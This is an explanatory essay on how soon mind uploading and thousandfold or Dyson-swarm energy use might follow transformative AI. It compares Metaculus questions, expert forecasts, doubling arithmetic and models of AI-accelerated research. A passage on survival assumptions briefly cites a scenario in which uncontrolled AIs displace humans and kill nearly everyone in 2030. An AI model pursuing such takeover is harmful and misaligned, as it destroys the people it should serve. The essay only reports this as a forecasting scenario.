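# Timelines for mind uploading and large-scale energy harvesting after transformative AI

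## What is being forecast and when the clock starts

Some forecasters expect mind uploading and large-scale energy harvesting within a few years of powerful AI. Mind uploading means running a computer model of a particular person's brain that keeps the person's memories and character. Large-scale energy harvesting means raising humanity's energy use a thousandfold or more, to what a planet could supply and eventually to the output of the Sun. Nobody can do either today, and the dispute is mostly about how long after powerful AI each would arrive.

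Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress at the evaluation organization METR, makes one of the bolder predictions. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes her as predicting that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft after a year or two of work. Epoch AI divides predictions of this kind into two claims. The first, which it considers quite plausible, is that AI gets much better very quickly once it automates AI research. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build nearly anything in a couple of years. Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has analyzed this second claim carefully. It suggests defining a technology concretely, writing down what the AI can do, and only then estimating the time. It could think of only one public example of such an analysis,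 a study of solar power after AGI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus doubt that uploading will come within five years of AGI. One listing of the site's questions shows a 4.5% chance, and the question's own page shows 1%.

### Choosing a starting point

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, measures his timeline from roughly this point. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and technology at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this second definition depends on AI's effects rather than its abilities, the two need not arrive together. For example, AGI would change little if few firms adopted it.

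Neither term is precise enough to time a five-year interval. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she tries to avoid "AGI" altogether, because people water it down as systems improve. OpenAI's version requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a good deal hangs on that "most". Forecasters have proposed sharper milestones, listed here roughly from the earliest to the latest:

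- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- Cotra counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She admits that the threshold is arbitrary.
- Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, asked three forecasters when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. He also asked when energy use would reach 1,000 times its present level, so the gap between a forecaster's two answers is itself a forecast of the interval.
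- Cotra's "self-sufficient AI" is a population of AIs, along with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain it, that could go on copying itself if every human died.

The choice of starting point can matter more than any disagreement about technology. Suppose someone expects AI to automate its own research in one year, robots to take over physical labor five years later, and the first upload three years after that. The upload then comes eight years after AI automates its own research, but only three years after robots take over physical labor. Cotra similarly argues in a later Planned Obsolescence post that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

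That post also divides automation into three grades. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when it can make some progress, however slow, without humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra guesses that AI research might take a couple of years to go from adequacy to parity and up to another year to reach supremacy. Many would call any of these grades "automated AI research", even though the first and last could be about three years apart.

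Automation of physical work comes later still, for reasons given in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Cognitive tasks leave more data to learn from and avoid the frictions of the physical world. Once a developer has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies, while even a perfect robot design still needs factories, and Forethought expects robot production to take years to reach the millions. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the same contrast between copying software and manufacturing machines. An "industrial explosion" is the accelerating growth of physical production that might follow once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labor.

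A forecast that counts from AGI has to include the time it takes to build a robot workforce. Counting from when robots have replaced physical labor excludes that time, so the interval will look short. Robots may also never reach that point. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it might never happen.

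### What would count as an upload

Whole-brain emulation, the technical route to uploading, is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, while an emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal processes as the brain.

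Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary carries far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace or report that there is none.

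Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. To count as an emulation at all, a model must meet a baseline they call "minimal brain emulation". They treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured against the biological original, so a claim of successful emulation does not by itself show that the model is faithful. How much detail a faithful model needs is an open empirical question, and candidates range from neurons and synapses down to individual molecules.

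Forecasts of uploading also use different standards for success. The weakest standard is a model that behaves like a human brain, but not like any particular person's. It would perceive, talk and learn as people do, including in situations its makers never tested. The data could come from any donor or from several. The original wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, combined data from several worms.

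A stricter standard requires the model to behave like one particular person. A composite of several brains would not meet it, because the model must preserve whatever makes that person's brain different from others. This is harder to test, but possible. Relatives could ask the model about unrecorded events, and friends could watch how it handles a new quarrel or a new job over months. If recordings of the living brain were available, researchers could compare the model's activity with them. Zanichelli and colleagues include a complete personality profile and learning over years at the top of their scale for a model's outputs.

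The strictest standard is that the model *is* the person, so that someone who goes through the procedure wakes up as the upload. No measurement settles whether an upload meets this standard. Suppose engineers run two copies from a single scan. Both remember the same childhood and pass every test their relatives can think of, and then they lead separate lives. Any evidence that one is the original person is equally evidence that the other is, yet two people with separate lives do not seem to be one person. Someone who thinks a person continues wherever memory and character continue may accept an upload as survival, while someone who thinks a person is a particular living body will conclude that the person has died and been replaced by a very good copy. They can agree on every fact about the scan and the model and still disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Synapse-level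 mapping destroys the brain it maps, so this disagreement has practical importance for anyone considering the procedure.

A forecast about uploading can be right or wrong by a fixed date only under the two weaker standards.

### Energy on the scale of planets and stars

The usual yardstick for very large energy use is the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 as a rough guide to the kinds of extraterrestrial civilization a radio telescope might detect. He defined Type I as a technological level close to Earth's at the time, using 4 × 10^12 watts, Type II as a civilization able to harness the energy of its own star, at 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III as one with the energy of its galaxy, at 4 × 10^37 watts (original wording reproduced in Ćirković 2016).

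On that definition humanity has already passed Type I. Nearly everyone now uses a later version by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1973 moved Type I up to 10^16 watts and added a decimal step for each further factor of ten. Type 1.1 is 10^17 watts, and so on, which puts Type II at 10^26. Later writers turned his steps into a formula:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. People use roughly 180,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy a year (energy counted before losses in power stations and engines). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gets the same value from a 2024 total of 620 exajoules, or about 172,000 terawatt-hours.

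The Kardashev scale is logarithmic, so a K of 0.73 means that present power use is one five-hundredth of the Type I level of 10^16 watts, not three-quarters of it. Type I is about 6% of the sunlight that reaches the top of the Earth's atmosphere, which Ćirković gives as 1.74 × 10^17 watts. A thousandfold increase from today would bring humanity to 2 × 10^16 watts, a little past Type I.

Going much further means collecting sunlight that misses the Earth. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light. Each collector follows its own orbit, unlike the solid shell often pictured in popular accounts, so builders could start with a few and add more for as long as material lasted. The swarm would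 be useful long before it was complete, since capturing 1% of the Sun's light would give about 200 billion times present energy use. Because a swarm can be built gradually, "a Dyson swarm" is a vague target to forecast.

### The doubling arithmetic

Anything that reproduces itself at a steady rate doubles at regular intervals, and the number of doublings needed for a given increase is the base-2 logarithm of that increase. A thousandfold increase takes about 10 doublings. Reaching Type I, which is 500 times present energy use, takes about 9. Reaching the Sun's whole output, which is 19 trillion times present energy use, takes about 44.

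| Doubling time | 1,000 times today's use (10 doublings) | Type I (9 doublings) | The Sun's whole output (44 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 20 years | 18 years | 88 years |
| One year | 10 years | 9 years | 44 years |
| One month | 10 months | 9 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Two weeks | 20 weeks | 18 weeks | 1 year 8 months |

The rows roughly span the published estimates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a fully automated economy using present technology could double in about a year, or about two years if it saved moderately. Epoch AI describes Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in a matter of weeks. Centauri Dreams, a site on interstellar research, reports a much slower projection from conventional energy trends that reaches Type I in 2371, which implies a doubling about every 39 years.

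The table can also be used to work out how fast growth must be to meet a five-year forecast. If growth began on the first day, a thousandfold increase within five years would require doubling every six months, and reaching the Sun's whole output would require doubling about every 41 days.

Growth cannot begin on the first day, though. A simple way to write the whole interval is

T = R + B + n × D

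where R is the research time from the chosen starting point to a workable design, B is the time to build the first plant that can reproduce itself, n is the number of doublings and D is the doubling time. Take two years of research, one year for the first plant and a doubling time of one month. The thousandfold increase then arrives after 3 years and 10 months, of which growth accounts for only 10 months. With a doubling time of one year the total is 13 years and growth is most of it. So people who believe in fast doubling ought to argue mainly about research and first construction, and people who believe in slow doubling can nearly ignore both.

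The same sum applies to uploading, with n at or near zero. The first upload needs one scan and one working model, so the total depends almost entirely on R and B, unless the scanners or computers are so large that industry has to grow before anyone can build them.

The value of n depends on where growth begins. In the table, the new industry starts at today's 20 terawatts. If it starts instead from a single 20-megawatt plant that has to build everything else itself, it needs another 20 doublings to match the present energy system. At one doubling a month, that adds 20 months.

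The sum also treats D as fixed, but it would change. Robots and factories should get cheaper to make as experience accumulates, and Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every third doubling, until it reaches a floor of two weeks. Ten doublings then take a little over 5 years instead of 10, and 44 take about 7 years instead of 44. Scarcity of land, minerals or places to dump heat would lengthen the doubling time, probably late in the expansion, because the last three of any ten doublings install seven-eighths of the final capacity and so need most of the land and metal. If each of those three took two years instead of one, a 10-year expansion would take 13.

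## The forecasts people have made

Most published numerical forecasts for mind uploading and large-scale energy use come from Metaculus and a handful of professional AI forecasters. Their median forecasts for energy use, converted into doublings, range from a little over one doubling by five years after AGI to ten doublings in about four years.

### Metaculus on the five years after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions. Volunteers enter estimates, and the site combines them into a community forecast. Unless a question states otherwise, forecasters must assume that AGI did not cause human extinction.

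A user called will_aldred opened the question "Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?" on July 22, 2024. The 1% chance mentioned earlier dates from November 2025, when 76 people had answered, and the 4.5% that Metaculus listed dates from mid-2026, when 85 had. Nine new answers, plus any changes by the original 76 people, were enough to more than quadruple the estimate.

*Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction* (will_aldred, 2024) requires only that builders have started a swarm, not that they have finished it. Even so, 46 forecasters gave this a 0.3% chance in November 2025. About a year earlier, 37 forecasters had given it 1%, and Metaculus displayed a range of 0.1% to 10% around that figure.

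In early 2025, 19 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption* (2024), with a median forecast of 425,000 terawatt-hours a year. By November, 28 people had answered and the median had barely changed, but the upper end of the range had fallen from 1.65 million to 967,000. The table compares the November figures with the roughly 180,000 terawatt-hours a year that people use now.

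| | Terawatt-hours a year | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the range | 243,000 | 1.35 | 0.4 |
| Median | 422,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Upper end of the range | 967,000 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Thousandfold increase, for comparison | 180,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

If all the growth in the median forecast came in the five years after AGI, world energy use would double about every four years. Its fastest doubling so far took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978. Still, these forecasters think a thousandfold increase is very unlikely. In early 2025 they gave a 0.4% chance to anything above 100 million terawatt-hours, which is slightly more than Type I and a bit over half the level a thousandfold increase would reach.

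Metaculus forecasters are more optimistic about some other developments that might follow AGI. On the page for the uploading question, they gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available within the same five years. They gave a 20% chance that fusion would supply more than a tenth of the world's energy. They also expected the world economy to be growing at 7.4% a year by then, a rate that would double it in about ten years. They seem to think that uploading and Dyson swarms are much harder than other futuristic technologies, or at least much slower to build.

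### The 2023 dialogue

In a 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated, Ajeya Cotra (then at the funder Open Philanthropy), Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) each drew a probability distribution for the year when energy use would be 1,000 times greater than now. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. That puts the two events about four years apart in Kokotajlo's forecasts and about 110 years apart in Erdil's.

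Kokotajlo later said he expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three years after that. The thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings, would come around the same time or shortly afterwards, depending on how fast the robot economy doubled. Most of the four years would therefore go to research and initial construction, with the doublings coming near the end.

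Erdil's median date of 2177 for a thousandfold increase in energy use is less conservative than it looks. It requires ten doublings from 2023, or one every 15 years, so energy use would have to grow faster than its record pace of 1960 to 1978 for a century and a half. The gap between his median dates for AI and for energy use also overstates how slow he expects construction to be, because his forecast for AI has a very long tail. He gave a one-in-five chance that AI would need more than 175 years to automate remote work. In those futures energy use would presumably still be below the thousandfold mark in 2177, so they make up two-fifths of the 50% probability he puts on missing that date.

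Erdil's main reason for caution was a general distrust of arguments that lead to wild conclusions. He said that one can tell equally compelling stories in which energy use does and does not rise a thousandfold within 10 or 20 years, and that he found it hard to judge how much either should change his view. Kokotajlo thought that building models and debating them was a better guide to the truth than how wild a conclusion seemed. Erdil answered with an analogy to fractional Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes less than their own calculation recommends because the calculation might be wrong.

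Erdil's caution makes most sense when nobody has checked the steps of an argument, and it should count for less as people check them. The participants in this dialogue did not check them. After a few exchanges they set energy aside to focus on remote jobs, and spent most of their three hours on questions such as how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks and how much further spending on computing could rise.

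Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed Hofstadter's law, the half-serious rule that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the rule into account. Erdil would apply it by multiplying the forecast time. Kokotajlo thought it applied to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not to those made by extending a trend. He said nobody would halve the slope of a graph of computer-chip progress to allow for it. By this standard, the law seems to apply to his own energy forecast, because self-replicating factories have no trend line to extend and a forecast about them has to come from imagining the steps.

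#### A disagreement in the comments

One reader of the dialogue gave less than a 0.1% chance that energy use would increase a thousandfold within 10 to 20 years, noting that it had risen only about tenfold in the previous century and that people need five to ten years to build a sizable power plant. Another reader strongly disagreed, and considered Dyson spheres quite plausible within five years of AGI if neither policy nor coordination held growth back. A third added that growth rates from human industry are weak evidence about an economy that a million superintelligent AIs had designed to grow faster.

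The first two readers' forecasts start from different dates. The 0.1% estimate covers a period that began in 2023, whether or not AGI arrives during it, while the reply covers the five years after AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could accept both. "Quite plausible" is also vague, since it could mean a 10% chance or a 60% one.

### Forecasts of uploading and Dyson swarms this decade

Kokotajlo has also given a date for Dyson swarms. In 2021 he wrote a story about the years up to 2026 and stopped before the most dramatic part. He later said that the continuation would probably have reached Dyson swarms around 2028 or 2029. A reader replied that this was 99.9999% certain not to happen, and doubted that machines could take apart a planet the size of Mercury within months.

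Kokotajlo answered that no known law of physics rules it out. With mature technology, he thought, construction might take less than a year or a couple of years, depending on how fast tiny self-replicating machines could double. He started from a published plan that dismantles Mercury in about 30 years with a doubling time of five years, and scaled it down in proportion:

- With a doubling time of six months, the job takes 3 years.
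- With a doubling time of one month, it takes 6 months.

The arithmetic is right for the growth phase, which is about six doublings in each case, but it leaves out the time to invent the machines and build the first ones. It also assumes that the work can go ten or sixty times faster without hitting some other limit. When a critic raised the problem of waste heat on Mercury, Kokotajlo agreed that it was tricky and said he would like someone who knows more physics and engineering to attempt a design.

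Kokotajlo was also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that follows AI month by month. An accompanying display labels technologies as science fiction, emerging or existing. *Brain uploading by October 2028*, a mailing list post (Clark, 2025), reports that the display lists brain uploading as emerging in April 2028 and existing in October 2028. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027, less than a year before uploading exists.

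The exact month given for uploading, October 2028, looks like a detail added to fill out the scenario rather than a median forecast, and it has no stated probability. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Filan, co-author Eli Lifland said that the team tried to choose the most likely course on the most important points, such as when AI takes off and how governments respond. The team then had to fill in many specifics that it considered individually unlikely, which Lifland defended as unavoidable in a detailed scenario.

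In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for its Automated Coder milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In the scenario AI was close to automating all coding in early 2027, so the new median is still more than a year later. If the scenario's later events kept the same spacing, uploading would arrive in early 2030, but the revision doesn't address how long uploading would take after coding is automated.

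Cotra's "year or two" prediction for nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft implies a similar speed for uploading and Dyson swarms, though it mentions neither. Epoch AI objects that this treats a shortage of very capable workers as the main obstacle to any technology, when some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are much harder to develop than others, such as axes.

One Metaculus question, which will_aldred links to on the Dyson swarm question's page, comes close to testing Cotra's claim. Forty forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that another spacecraft will have overtaken Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft so far, within five years of AGI. Voyager 1 is about one light-day away, so a ship traveling near the speed of light would pass it within days. It is hard to believe both forecasts unless several years separate AGI from Cotra's population of superhuman AIs or nobody launches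 such a ship.

### Forecasts of emulation without the AGI condition

Other forecasters have estimated when a human brain will be emulated, without conditioning on AGI. In Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019), 173 forecasters gave a median date of November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave only a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. By mid-2026, the site showed a 0.5% chance of uploading before AGI.

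The mid-2026 median on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. That is 43 years before the emulation forecast, and AGI would be available to help for most of that time. The gap may overstate how slow people now think emulation would be, because the emulation question dates from 2019 and some of the answers may be old. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away to 2033 by February 2026. A forecaster who expected AGI around 2070 when answering the emulation question might give a much earlier date for emulation today.

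People close to the neuroscience also expect brain emulation to take a long time. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay that draws on discussions with more than 50 researchers, calls emulating a human brain within our lifetime a monumental task and counts only a few hundred researchers working on it worldwide.

A rough extrapolation of progress in neural recording can produce dates in the second half of the century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can now record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times more than 25 years ago, or a doubling every 3.8 years. At the same pace, going from one million neurons to the roughly 86 billion in a human brain would take about 16 more doublings, or roughly 62 years, which gives a date in the late 2080s.

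If AI made progress in recording ten times faster, the same 16 doublings would take about six years. Two people who agree on all the neuroscience could therefore put the first upload half a century apart if only one of them expects that speed-up. These figures are not a forecast of uploading, because an emulation might not need a recording of every neuron, and recording is only one part of the job.

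### How much weight the numbers can bear

The samples are small. The energy median comes from 28 people, and the Dyson swarm forecast fell by more than two-thirds in a year while the number of forecasters rose from 37 to 46. For some related questions, the range is so wide that the median is not very informative. For example, Metaculus displays a range of $138 to $381,000 for what an hour of an emulation's experienced time would first cost.

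The forecasts also fit together poorly. In mid-2026 Metaculus had a median of September 2027 for the first *weakly* general AI and a median of 28 months from there to superintelligence. Together these put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Medians do not have to add up exactly, and different people answered each question, but the mismatch suggests that the difference between two Metaculus dates could be off by more than a few years.

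Nobody has a track record on questions like these. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the series, was written by someone then working for the site and warned that forecasters have less of a record over such long periods. It advised deferring to the community on short-term geopolitics, but looking at forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to some long-term forecasts. There is very little reasoning to look at for these questions. By November 2025, the uploading question had nine comments and the Dyson swarm question had one.

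Forecasters also have weak incentives to be accurate. Metaculus has scheduled these questions to resolve on January 1, 2036, so a careless forecaster risks very little for a decade. The median forecast for general AI is November 2030, which leaves nearly half of the probability on dates for which "five years after AGI" would fall after the scheduled resolution.

It is hard to test such forecasts with bets, as Kokotajlo's exchanges with one reader show. The reader offered him a €10,000 bet on whether energy use in 2027 would exceed 31.6 times its 2023 level, the level implied by a constant growth rate and a thousandfold increase in 2031. Kokotajlo declined, saying that his median for 2027 was the same as the reader's because he expected the explosive growth to come later. The reader then proposed a bet on superintelligence arriving by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo declined again, because he would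 be risking money before AGI, when he values it most, to win money afterwards. The first reply matters more for judging his forecast, because the fast and slow views imply nearly the same energy use until a robot economy starts. Several more years of ordinary growth in energy use would therefore not count against him unless AGI had already arrived.

The energy forecasts are hard to compare partly because their wording defines AGI differently. Five years after the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI is September 2032, while five years after the median date for general AI is November 2035. With a doubling time of six months, the extra three years would allow a sixtyfold increase.

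The two questions also differ in whether they assume that humanity survives. The Metaculus series does, but Habryka asked about "humanity or its descendants", which could include AIs that had displaced humans. In the more pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, as Lifland described it to Filan, an industrial explosion begins in 2028 and AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. Energy use in that scenario could count toward Habryka's thousandfold increase, but the Metaculus series excludes the scenario. Forecasters who think that the fastest growth would come from AIs nobody controls should therefore give different answers to the two questions.

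### Disagreements about AI and about the physical world

Comparing each forecast's date for AI with its date for the physical technology helps show where people disagree. The intervals between the two dates are rough, for the reasons above.

| Forecast | AI milestone | Physical milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable, 2027 | 1,000 times the energy use, 2031 | 4 years |
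| Erdil, 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable, about 2065 | 1,000 times the energy use, 2177 | About 110 years |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, end of 2027 | Brain uploading, October 2028 | Under 1 year |
| Metaculus | First general AI, November 2030 | Human brain emulated in full, November 2073 | 43 years |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts were 38 years apart on when AI could do remote jobs and 146 years apart on large-scale energy harvesting. So most of their disagreement about energy is over how long it would take after AI can do those jobs, even allowing for Erdil's long tail.

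The evidence since 2023 gives good reasons to expect AGI sooner, but it is much less informative about how quickly a factory could copy itself or how long it takes to scan a brain. Erdil had guessed that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it reached that standard in less than two. In the follow-up discussion to Habryka's dialogue, he cut his median for automating remote jobs from 40 years to 30. Cotra also shortened her timelines, because AI agents had improved on multi-hour tasks almost twice as fast as she expected. But she noted that non-programmers were getting less practical use out of AI than she had predicted.

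Some disagreements are about the physical world, and better evidence about AI would not settle them. People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still differ on how fast machines can gather the materials for more machines, how much heat the Earth or Mercury can get rid of, and how much of a brain an emulation has to copy.

Other disagreements are about how people will respond. Erdil agreed that perfect emulations of a productive worker would eventually transform the economy, but he expected a delay of a few years, perhaps a decade, because people would not start using them immediately. The reader who considered Dyson spheres plausible within five years of AGI made an exception for policy and coordination, since people might choose to restrain a technology that works.

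The hardest disagreement to classify is about how much intelligence can reduce the time needed for experiments and construction. The reader who gave less than 0.1% thought that AGI could build more power plants at once, but was very unlikely to build any single plant much faster than people do. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to design an industry that does not depend on such plants. Whether he is right depends partly on how capable the AI is and partly on how much of the waiting in research and construction is physically necessary.

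## How much AI could shorten research and development

Uploading and Dyson swarms would probably need decades more research at the current human pace, so every fast forecast includes a guess about how much AI could shorten that research. Rapid improvement in AI itself is the easier to accept of the two claims that JS Denain and Anson Ho separate in their Epoch AI essay. They think the known bottlenecks do not clearly look strong enough to prevent it.

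Even if they are right, it does not follow that enough of these better AIs could invent almost anything within a few years. AI research suits AIs unusually well because its experiments run on computers. Rapid progress there would show how capable the AIs are, but not how much work other technologies need. If AIs do research 100 times faster than people, a technology that would have taken people 50 years takes six months, and one that would have taken them 5,000 years takes 50 years. Knowing how fast the AIs are is not enough to tell which of these cases uploading resembles.

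A very large speed-up could make such differences unimportant only if the work consisted entirely of thinking. In that case, 5,000 years of work would take about two days at a million times human speed.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to cause a "technology explosion", a large and sustained rise in the rate of progress across technology in general. They think a century's worth of progress in ten years is more likely than not.

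They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would have to be hired to do the same thinking. Each year, bigger training runs and better algorithms together improve AI as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, and developers could use that gain to run about ten times as many equally capable AIs on the same chips. The computing power available for running AIs also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

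This makes little difference to the total as long as AI contributes only a small part of it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, the total grows at roughly AI's pace. They consider two scenarios for the decade after that:

- In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running AIs doubles each year. Research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion, but the yearly rates multiply to ten million.)
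- In the aggressive one, AI also speeds up the improvement of its own software. Research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the decade.

More effort does not bring progress in proportion. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones cost more. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate each other's work. On the paper's assumptions, 100 times as many researchers do about as much in a year as the original number would if they worked 30 times faster. The model combines the two effects in one equation:

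g = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, and dividing by A^2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find. If effort grows 4% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate raises A about 3.5-fold.

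For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. The total increase required is about 620-fold. Even the conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of more than 10,000, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would bring over 300 years' worth of progress.

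Most of that progress comes late in the decade, which matters for a five-year forecast. Solving the same equation for shorter periods, with effort growing smoothly from parity and no physical limits at all, gives these amounts:

| Time after parity | Ordinary progress, conservative | Ordinary progress, aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2 years | 8 years | 31 years |
| 3 years | 21 years | 97 years |
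| 5 years | 81 years | 256 years |
| 10 years | 279 years | 658 years |

The ten-year conservative figure is slightly below the paper's own, which comes from a separate numerical calculation. Cotra's "year or two" would therefore bring between two and 31 years of ordinary progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that a rise in research effort could take effect only after a fixed lag of a few years. As they point out, a lag would only delay their accelerated decade, but it could take up most of a five-year forecast. With a three-year lag, the first five years in the conservative scenario would bring about 11 years of progress instead of 81.

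The conservative scenario also applies the equation to a ten million-fold increase in research effort, although economists estimated its exponents from a period when effort grew only about 20-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse test an alternative, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers stop helping much sooner because progress has to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. Under this alternative, a ten million-fold increase raises growth to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the ordinary 1.5% they use for this test. But the alternative leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, and they concede that once this is included, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

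The model also describes only average progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields while medicine and particle physics made none. This is a good defense of their claim, but it makes the claim less useful for forecasting uploading. A tenfold speed-up starting at the Metaculus median date for general AI would bring brain emulation forward from 2073 to early 2035, just within five years of general AI. That assumes brain science speeds up as much as the average field, and that forecasters had not already allowed for AI's help when they chose 2073. Epoch AI makes a similar complaint about forecasts of economic growth, which is that knowing world output had risen a hundredfold would not tell anyone whether people could upload their brains.

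### Work that thinking cannot speed up

A project that would take people 20 years might involve 16 years of thinking, which includes designing experiments, writing code and analyzing data, and four years of waiting for physical processes, such as cells growing or materials wearing out. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would do the thinking in about two months, but the four years of waiting would remain. The project would take about 4.2 years, which is less than five times faster.

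If w is the share of the project that consists of waiting, then

total speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / 100)

The total speed-up cannot exceed 1/w, however fast the thinking becomes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a project that would take people 50 years.

| Share spent waiting | Speed-up with thinking 100 times faster | Limit with instant thinking | Time for a 50-year project, thinking 100 times faster |
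|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 1 year |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 | 5.5 years |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 10.4 years |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20.3 years |

A project with more than five years of unavoidable waiting will miss a five-year deadline no matter how intelligent the AI is. In the original 20-year example, speeding up thinking 1,000 times instead of 100 times would save less than two months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a much more optimistic conclusion because they assume that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though less and less efficiently. In the fixed-share calculation, no amount of thinking can replace an hour of waiting. They treat research as about 70% thinking and 30% physical labor and equipment. If laboratories stayed at their present size, ten million times as much thinking would still be equivalent to about 80,000 times as much research. They calculate that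 physical limits raise the amount of thinking needed for ten times the normal rate of progress by a factor of only about 3.7, and they allow for a factor of ten to be safe.

The right answer for a particular project lies between these, depending on how much of the waiting a clever researcher could avoid. Suppose the four years of waiting consist of eight six-month experiments, each depending on the one before. A researcher could shorten this wait in three main ways.

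Better experimental design could shorten the project further. With AI reasoning so abundant, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful experiments and analyzing the results. If that halved the number of experiments needed, the project would take a little over two years, and the total speed-up would rise from 4.8 times to 9.3 times.

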